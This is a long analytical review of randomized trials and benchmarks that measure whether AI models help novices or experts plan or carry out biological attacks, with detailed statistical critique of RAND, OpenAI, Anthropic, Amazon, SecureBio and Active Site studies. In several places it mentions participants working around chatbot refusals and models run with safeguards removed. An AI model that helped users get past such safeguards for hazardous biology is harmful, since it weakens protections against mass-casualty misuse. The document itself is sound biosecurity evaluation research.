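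Researchers can better support a claim of safety with an equivalence test, in which they first decide how large an effect would matter and then check whether their data rule out an effect that large. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this test whenever a result is not significant.

If the smallest gain that matters is one point, RAND's scores rule out an average gain of that size at the usual 5% level. OpenAI's scores for experts don't, because the observed gain was 0.88 points. The two scales measure different things, so a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on the other. Still, RAND's results provide some real evidence against a large effect from the chatbots it tested, while the evidence from OpenAI for a modest effect is weak.

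### Safeguards and paper plans

The chatbots in RAND's study had their safeguards in place. One refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. The other was more forthcoming, but it gave useful answers in small pieces that users had to spend time checking. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested fine-tuned models or models without guardrails, which they thought might be less capable at the time.

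This omission limits what the study can show about open weights. The results of the team that was good at getting around refusals partly make up for it, because the chatbot seems to have contributed little to that team's winning plan. But this was only one team, and its chatbot still had its safeguards.

OpenAI's trial came closer to testing the effect of an open-weight model. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent appreciable time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' accuracy improved about three and a half times as much as the students'. The experts may have improved more because their model was unrestricted or because they knew enough to use it well, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

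The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in a later trial, OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. This design separates the effect of refusals from the effect of expertise, because the two versions can be compared among experts and among novices.

Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. OpenAI was surprised by how easily its participants found step-by-step instructions online. Because bioterrorism is still rare, OpenAI suggested that access to laboratories and practical expertise is probably the bigger obstacle. Testing whether a model helps with the practical work requires a laboratory trial, such as the one the research group Active Site later ran with novices.

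Time limits may also make planning exercises too reassuring. OpenAI's volunteers had an afternoon, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools. A real attacker could take months and ask colleagues for help. RAND gave its teams seven weeks, which was more realistic, but the longer format was one reason it had so few teams.

### Anthropic's ratios

Anthropic has run planning trials with several generations of its Claude models, usually reporting the result as a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares earlier studies, including a 2025 trial with eight to ten people in each group. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

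Unlike the MIT hackathon, this trial compared a weaker model with a stronger one, and the group using the stronger model did better. With groups this small, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. A trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations (1.3 times the typical spread of individual scores), and smaller differences are harder to detect. Anthropic reported the ratios without a significance test.

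Vaccaro and colleagues defend ratios because they are easy to understand and allow comparisons between tasks with different scales. However, a ratio doesn't show the starting score. A rise from 2 to 5 points out of 100 and a rise from 30 to 75 are both increases by a factor of 2.5, but only the second ends with a mostly complete plan.

If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, the result may be due to chance, because a control group of ten can easily have no successes even if one person in ten would normally succeed.

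Anthropic's later trials with biologists show that comparing ratios across studies can be misleading. In late 2025 it reported that biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In 2026 it ran a trial with 33 biologists to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organizations. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, about 1.7 times the internet-only group's average of 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

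The ratio in the 2026 trial is about 1.7, well below the 2.53 for the much weaker Opus 4. The lower ratio doesn't show that Claude had become less helpful, because the participants and tasks were different and a control group score of 0.37 limits the ratio to at most 2.7. The gap of 0.27 points is more informative. It is also harder to attribute to chance than the 2025 figures, and it suggests that by 2026 a leading model could improve what trained biologists wrote.

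The trials tested closed models, so for open weights they mainly help forecast what a freely available model might do once it becomes as capable as the model tested, provided that removing its safeguards doesn't make it less capable. They don't show what any current open-weight model adds beyond internet access.

### Five hundred and twenty-seven planners

The largest planning trial appeared in July 2026, in the same paper that lists Anthropic's ratios. Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear science. The paper counts each person as a "red team". Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological fields played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Those in the nuclear field played a smuggler with a larger budget.

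In each field, the researchers divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. One group planned for six hours with a search engine. Another used an unreleased language model from the start. The third planned with a search engine, then revised the plan with the model on another day. Biology had 139 participants: 49 used the model from the start and 90 began without it.

At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether the planner had used the model. Staff had removed giveaways, such as remarks about what the chatbot had suggested. The paper calls this double-blind, but only the graders were blinded, because the participants knew which tools they had.

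The researchers counted a gain as material uplift only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological field met all three criteria. Biology showed the least cause for concern of the four fields.

This trial is better evidence than RAND's against a large effect on novices' biological plans. With 49 people in one group and 90 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation. OpenAI's study, with 25 people per group, had the same chance only if the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations. Both figures are before correction for multiple tests.

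The result is still not evidence of no effect. Because the rule requires a gain in both comparisons, a model could help people write plans from scratch and still be judged safe if it didn't also help them revise plans. This could realistically happen, because in at least one field the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. A rule this strict puts protecting developers from false alarms ahead of detecting real effects, and both OpenAI and Vaccaro and colleagues think that priority should be reversed for catastrophic risks.

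The comparison of revised plans has a different flaw, which is that it is only a before-and-after test, even though the trial was randomized. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come from the four extra hours of work. If anything, this should exaggerate the model's help, which makes the lack of material uplift in biology a little more convincing.

The experts' scores were also an unreliable measure, because qualified graders can disagree widely. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave the same plans 19.6%. The researchers compared the lower number with a 4% threshold they had based on past plots, so biology passed. It would have failed if they had used the higher number. This comparison was a separate check on how reliable the plans were, so it doesn't change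 the finding on uplift.

The biology results also show that a model can give good answers without providing uplift. Experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biological work as reaching expert-level instruction, but the model didn't materially improve the plans by the study's definition. Someone who saw only those ratings, as in a red-team exercise without a control group, might have reached a much more alarming conclusion.

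Amazon's choice of participants also limits its result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* argues that experts should be left out of such a trial because they can already plan an attack without AI. But experts gained more than students in OpenAI's trial, and biologists clearly gained in Anthropic's. Amazon's result can support a policy meant to keep millions of novices from gaining a new ability, but not one meant to keep a few trained people from becoming more dangerous.

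After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filter, and the model fell below the thresholds in a repeat test. That is a sensible response for a closed model, but a developer of open weights would need to know how the model performs without those protections.

### The guidelines of May 2026

None of these trials fully meets the standard proposed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which appeared in May 2026. Under its 33 guidelines, researchers should register their plans in advance, keep graders from knowing who had access to AI, check whether control participants secretly used it, and report effect sizes with confidence intervals. The paper recommends a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. It also recommends replacing the labels "significant" and "not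 significant" with a graded description of how strong the evidence is.

OpenAI did well on some of these points. It blinded its graders, disqualified control participants who used AI, and had a supervisor watch the experts' screens. But its footnote on total accuracy gives no p-value, so a reader can't tell whether the result would meet the stricter threshold. RAND reported exact p-values without confidence intervals, and Anthropic reported its 2025 ratios with neither. Amazon's trial comes closest to meeting all of these points, since it used blinded graders and decided beforehand how large a gain had to be to count.

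The threshold of 0.005, combined with the usual 80% power, requires nearly the same sample size as the advice from Vaccaro and colleagues, who would keep 0.05 and aim for 95% power so that trials rarely miss a real danger. Under either rule, a trial needs roughly 160 to 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, the range that the guidelines suggest when nothing better is known. No planning trial in biology has had groups that large.

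Vaccaro and colleagues differ from the guidelines on borderline results. With a p-value of 0.02, they would treat the model as possibly dangerous, while the guidelines would classify the evidence as suggestive. The guidelines cover every kind of AI trial, including studies of office work, where a false claim of benefit is the more common worry. A threshold that misses more real effects is harder to justify when deciding whether to release weights, because they cannot be withdrawn afterward.

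Registration is also harder, because protocols should be public under the guidelines, but a detailed protocol for a bioweapons study could itself be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential register and have independent reviewers check each plan before data collection begins. The guidelines are still untested, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for expert review and pilot studies before anyone uses them to make policy.

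## Written tests of biological knowledge

A trial with 527 planners is slow and expensive, and new models come out every few months, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which need no participants once the questions are written. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that benchmarks make up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most influential benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best models now score higher than every virologist who has taken it.

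### How the virology test works

SecureBio built the test with virologists who had, on average, almost six years of research experience. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of them together contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded material it judged too hazardous.

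The usual question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and no others. This lowers scores and widens the differences between them. Suppose a question has five statements and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get about 22% of whole questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%. Those are roughly the published scores of the virologists (22.1%) and of OpenAI's o3 (43.8%), the best model in the first round of testing. A score twice as high may therefore reflect a fairly modest difference in accuracy on individual statements. The strict scoring is still defensible, because one mistake can ruin an experiment.

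SecureBio set the expert baseline by giving each virologist questions from the specialties that person had listed. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. o3 beat 94% of them on the same questions. The baseline therefore reflects experts working alone and fairly quickly, although SecureBio's own account describes asking several colleagues for advice as a normal part of laboratory work.

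The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio was surprised at how often individual experts disagreed with it, and suspects that models do well because their training data include the views of so many specialists. It also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, which raises the question of who should grade the answers if a model knows more than these virologists.

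Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat all the experts. Comparisons with individual experts can be unreliable, because many answer only some of the questions. On another of SecureBio's tests, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### From a score to a danger

The first virology results came out in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published that week, treats them as proof of danger. It argues that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because chatbots now offer hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred virologists from top programs have had.

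The commentary could also cite other benchmarks. On the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for experts. On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols, o3 scored 78% and experts scored 79%. The virology test seemed to resolve the complaint that such tests cover only theory.

However, the multiplication is hasty because it assumes that a chatbot's users acquire the skill its score represents, and that lacking this skill had stopped them. SecureBio was more careful, noting that the test covers standard methods and doesn't measure how hazardous a model is.

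According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cited its tests in their safety documents, and the virology test came up throughout a House committee hearing on AI and biology. In the same review, SecureBio calls it an open question how scores translate into real-world risk.

AI Frontiers proposed filters that companies would lift for vetted researchers. Such filters don't restrict anyone who has downloaded the weights, so people who accept the test score as a measure of danger have a reason to oppose releasing weights at all.

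### Fifty-seven novices

Researchers can test whether users acquire the skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI gave benchmark questions to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. "In silico" means on a computer.

Ten participants, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude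 Opus 4, and participants could check one against another. The control group had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results.

People with access to models did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the virology test they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for the control group and 0.222 for experts. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, the same groups scored 0.413, 0.104 and 0.310. Experts outscored the people with models on only one of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, a test of general molecular biology. The largest gap between the model and control groups was on a coding task, at 0.778 against 0.167, and both groups scored zero on another coding task.

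Testing people who use the models provides much better evidence than a benchmark score alone, because it measures what people got out of the models. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253, while the best model scored 0.492 without human help. Many participants seem to have second-guessed correct answers. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, although users may get better at relying on it.

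The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for a virology question, at least three times as long as the experts. The comparison with the control group is also skewed, because that group consisted of non-experts with web search, and SecureBio had removed every virology question that non-experts could answer that way. The control group was therefore almost bound to fail, and its score of 5% is about what blind guessing would produce on questions with four or five statements.

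The size of the gap applies only to questions chosen for being hard to look up. That choice was reasonable, because a question that anyone can look up provides no evidence about marginal risk. But the study can't show what share of an attacker's problems are that hard to look up, and a random sample of practical virology questions would probably have produced a smaller ratio.

Low motivation may also have weakened the control group's performance. Zhang and colleagues note that most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat by using a chatbot. They also had little reason to persist with an unproductive search, and the rules let them stop if they had made no progress since the last half-hourly check. A determined attacker might get more out of the internet than they did.

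### Four times the odds

The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But the results section labels this as the interval for an odds ratio, which is not a ratio of accuracies.

Zhang and colleagues report that models raised novices' accuracy, the share of answers that are right, from about 5% to over 17%. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so they rose from about 0.053 (5 to 95) to 0.205 (17 to 83). That is a 3.9-fold increase, which is consistent with 4.16 given the rounding. The novices with models therefore had about four times the odds of a correct answer, but gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers (17% divided by 5% is 3.4).

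The two ratios are fairly close here because correct answers were rare, but they differ more as the control group's accuracy rises. If the control group had got half its answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant 81% accuracy with models, only 1.6 times the control group's. On the virology test, the scores of 0.277 and 0.051 give a ratio of 5.4 and an odds ratio of 7.1.

With a baseline of 5%, the published interval puts accuracy with models between 12% and 27%. Even the low end is more than double the baseline, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But at 17% accuracy, more than four in five answers were still wrong, and participants couldn't reliably tell which. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged about 45%, which would lead to a lot of wasted work in a laboratory.

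### The task that came with the paper

The one benchmark without a gain was a long virology design task, on which the control group averaged 0.582 and people with models averaged 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because they had given all participants the published paper describing the task's method, so participants only had to understand the right source rather than find it.

If that is correct, much of what the models contributed elsewhere may have been finding and sorting information. The measured uplift would then depend on what researchers give the control group. Someone who has a little training or a friend in the field might already know which paper to read, and a model would help them less than it would help a novice who doesn't know the paper exists. Both could have "internet access," so that baseline is less definite than it sounds.

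The explanation is also a guess the researchers made after seeing the result. The task had about 15 participants, too few to rule out a sizable effect in either direction. The group with models did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. Refusals may have contributed too, since two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers ran the task without human participants. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions for the last step from the human version, though this affected both groups. Giving the paper to a random half of each group would show how much having it matters.

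### Safeguards that few people noticed

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards do little to prevent misuse in realistic conditions.

This figure is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Language models produced it by reading participants' written comments, so it counts people who didn't mention a problem. The published percentages also fit a total of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so they can't be simple shares of participants. Many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory methods, which a well-designed safeguard should allow.

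Safeguards may have tightened since then. In SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5.5 assessment, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about dangerous pathogens, while GPT-5.5, with its content filter switched off, refused almost none. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), the University of Virginia researcher Stephen Turner writes that nearly every model refused when he asked AI agents to fact-check a review of this literature.

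If novices in 2025 could get what they wanted from closed models despite their safeguards, publishing weights added little to what they already had. Effective safeguards on closed models would reduce the total risk but increase the share that comes from open models.

### Answers and attacks

Turner's review, released as a preprint in late August 2026, examines how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Turner has spent about 15 years in and around biodefense and does not dismiss the people who build the tests. But a test can accurately measure a model's knowledge and still leave out most of what determines whether an attack happens.

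Ho and Berg assess the common benchmarks one by one and consider the virology test the most informative because it draws on practical experience. WMDP resembles a science quiz. ProtocolQA uses public protocols with artificial errors added, but an attacker could download the correct versions. None of these tests covers manual skill or the difficulty of secretly setting up a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous.

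Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, warn that uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory trials "should not be compared directly". They want researchers to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. A factor of four on written questions and a factor from a laboratory trial measure different quantities. Yet the review comes close to comparing them when it takes the 4.16 figure as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. A difference in that direction is plausible, because a laboratory trial published the same month found that models did not significantly help novices complete the work, but the two numbers can't show how large the difference is.

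*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats those two studies as complementary, with one testing reasoning and the other physical execution. It also describes a case neither covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and then pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. The novice's lack of laboratory skill would then matter much less, and the written scores would matter more. To answer this, critics who rely on the difficulty of laboratory work need evidence about whether such laboratories screen their customers.

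*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues against writing weak tests into law, given the gap between tests and attacks. It calls for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. The novice study partly meets that standard, since it has a control group but its tasks remain far from an attack.

### What cheap tests are good for

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* replies to these objections. It concedes that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood, that answers can leak into training data, and that each test soon becomes too easy for new models. But it says building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory trial large enough to be useful costs millions. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but by the time they finish a trial, the models it tested may be out of date. SecureBio compares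 benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which help researchers decide which drugs to test in clinical trials.

SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule out a danger, because a model that clearly lacks certain knowledge probably can't pass it on. But this holds only if the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, which for an open-weight model means also testing versions fine-tuned on biology.

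The leading models score above experts on the virology test, so their results are no longer reassuring. Harder questions can still distinguish between models. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

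Written tests might also give early warning of dangerous abilities. For *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt, the biologist behind the MIT exercises, tested whether models could work out a biological danger that scientists had not yet made public. Ten biologists using Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 28 points out of 100, and two with only web search averaged 43. When Esvelt, who knew the answer, questioned the model while trying not to give hints, it scored 80, and a smaller model scored 5. Esvelt suggests that an informed expert can detect such an ability before ordinary users can access it. A control group of two is far too small to measure uplift, and Esvelt acknowledges that the questions may have contained hints. Still, the gap between the two models is large, and developers could repeat the exercise with other unpublished threats.

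Despite their doubts, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in 2025 when it added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help amateurs. A company can loosen such protections if later evidence is reassuring. Releasing weights is irreversible, so an ambiguous score is a stronger argument for delaying a release, but delay also keeps the weights from legitimate users.

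SecureBio's longer-term plan is to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that predict how much a model helps people in a real laboratory. Researchers would compare the mistakes participants made in a trial with the benchmark questions that the model they used got wrong, then use the benchmark to estimate how much newer models would help. This requires trials with several models of different ability, but SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial so far large enough.

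## Randomized trials in the laboratory

The one laboratory trial that SecureBio considers large enough comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory. About half could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The two groups completed the core tasks at similarly low rates. Some readers concluded that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices whatever a chatbot tells them, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet.

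### Eight weeks at the bench

The five tasks together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first had to show that they could pipette, or measure out tiny volumes accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, and the last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. The virus was a harmless stand-in that can't replicate on its own. For safety, the team kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried the product of one into the next.

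Active Site recruited participants around Boston. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in the same well-equipped laboratory. They got no written protocols and no teaching beyond safety training, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The organizers blocked email and chat for both groups, and blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, for the control group.

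Participants with model access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models were all closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology. In that respect they were more like open-weight models than the guarded chatbots in RAND's planning study were.

The team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the participants started work. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team later replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded, and it lowered the threshold for producing a virus to a fifth of the original level because it had supplied too little material. It made both changes before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favor either group.

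The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and they have published their analysis code.

### Nine people out of 153

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit from models gave a P-value of 0.759. If models made no difference, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about three times in four.

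Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

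The widest gap was in growing cells, where the P-value of 0.059 was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). People with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models improved performance at growing cells.

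They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The analysis of regular attenders excludes 25 people who had been randomized, and people may have stopped coming because their work was going badly. The team also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, because it considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 1.25%, and neither P-value is close to that. The correction may be too strict here, as it may have been in OpenAI's planning trial, but one borderline result out of four is still weak evidence.

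### What so few successes can rule out

Active Site had expected many more people to succeed. Based on pilot simulations, it predicted that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and it calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. It forecast that 53% would succeed at growing cells without models, close to the actual 55%. But it expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA without models and 85.5% with them, and fewer than one in five did so in either group.

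With success this rare, the trial was too small to detect even a doubling. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a doubling from the observed 6.58% (five out of 76) to 13.16%, this gives 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.0043, or about 320 people per group. Active Site had 76 and 77. A one-sided test like the one it used needs fewer people, about 250 per group, but that is still more than three times as many as took part.

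The team calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised it to about 17%. With five successes in the control group, the planned test would have reached significance only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had succeeded.

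The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, a standard method gives a range from about 10 points lower with models to 7 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with models doubling the success rate or halving it, but not with the 22-point gain that the team had planned for.

The results also differed from what most experts had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people who forecast the outcome before it was known. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record in prediction contests, came closest at 8% and 16%.

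The survey also helps show how large a gain would matter. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. They said they would raise this to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. Active Site's results rule out a gain that large for the models of mid-2025. But the forecasters disagreed so widely about the risk of an outbreak that the median is a rough guide at best. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning Active Site's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

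*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what an AI evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Active Site measured how often novices finished separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together. But an attacker could study at night and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules prohibited. These differences affect how often anyone succeeds, but it is much harder to guess how they affect the gap in success rates between people with and without models.

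### Estimates made after the results

Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They had not planned this analysis in advance. It estimates that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

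Like the total-accuracy result in OpenAI's planning trial, this estimate deserves less trust than a planned one. The team decided to pool the tasks only after seeing how few people had succeeded. It did compare four models and pick one by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts data it hasn't seen, and the others gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The estimate of 1.42 is a good starting point for planning the next trial, but it only weakly supports saying that this one found uplift.

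The 1.42 estimate is also for a single task, so it does not measure AI's effect on making a virus. If three tasks were independent and AI raised the chance of success at each by 1.42 times, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. For the three core tasks in the trial, the same model gives a much smaller gain of 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Active Site makes a related mistake in its public summary. Right after the main result, it gives a "best estimate" that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times, without mentioning that these figures match the later model's interval for the core tasks. The trial's main comparison supports only the wider range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the estimate looks more precise to general readers than the planned analysis allows.

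The team also measured partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, but the steps aren't independent. Anyone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so an early lead carries through to later steps. The intermediate milestones that the team registered in advance, one per task, are better evidence. In every task except producing a virus, more people reached the milestone with models than without them.

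On balance, models probably helped people get started. Whether that matters depends on whether the people who are further along would finish with more time or all get stuck at the same hard step. In the DNA assembly task, the group with models did better at every step except the last, where the control group did slightly better.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The four researchers and ten participants all worked there, and the participants had no laboratory experience. OpenAI provided technical help and access to its o1 model. Five participants used o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed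 could try again.

Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people with the model and two without. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as wide as the largest one, three against one, would occur by chance about half the time.

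Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people have trouble, but it makes the success rates almost useless as a measure of uplift. The researchers acknowledge that the help may explain why so many participants succeeded without AI. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no effect.

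The most useful findings came from watching volunteers work. An early version of the study used ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but volunteers then lost time reading its long answers.

The team prefers description to significance tests, which puts it at odds with Active Site. The team argues that people and circumstances vary too much for formal tests, and that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. This is reasonable for a company that can adjust a model after release. But publishing weights is a yes-or-no decision, and whoever makes it needs some estimate of how large the effect is, which description alone can't supply.

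A small laboratory test by Anthropic provides even weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues cite it from Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes the test in its comparison of human studies, listing eight participants and no evidence of uplift. If they worked in two groups of four, the result would have been statistically significant only if everyone in one group succeeded and no one in the other did.

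Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model.

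These findings are compatible with Active Site's. Writing a protocol that would work is different from carrying it out. Novices' success with a model also doesn't show that the model caused it, since five people in Active Site's control group completed the core tasks without one.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that beat experts on written tests helped novices so little. One is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone makes it easier to learn how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. Novices also may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced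 that models would have helped.

Another possibility is that participants used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped much.

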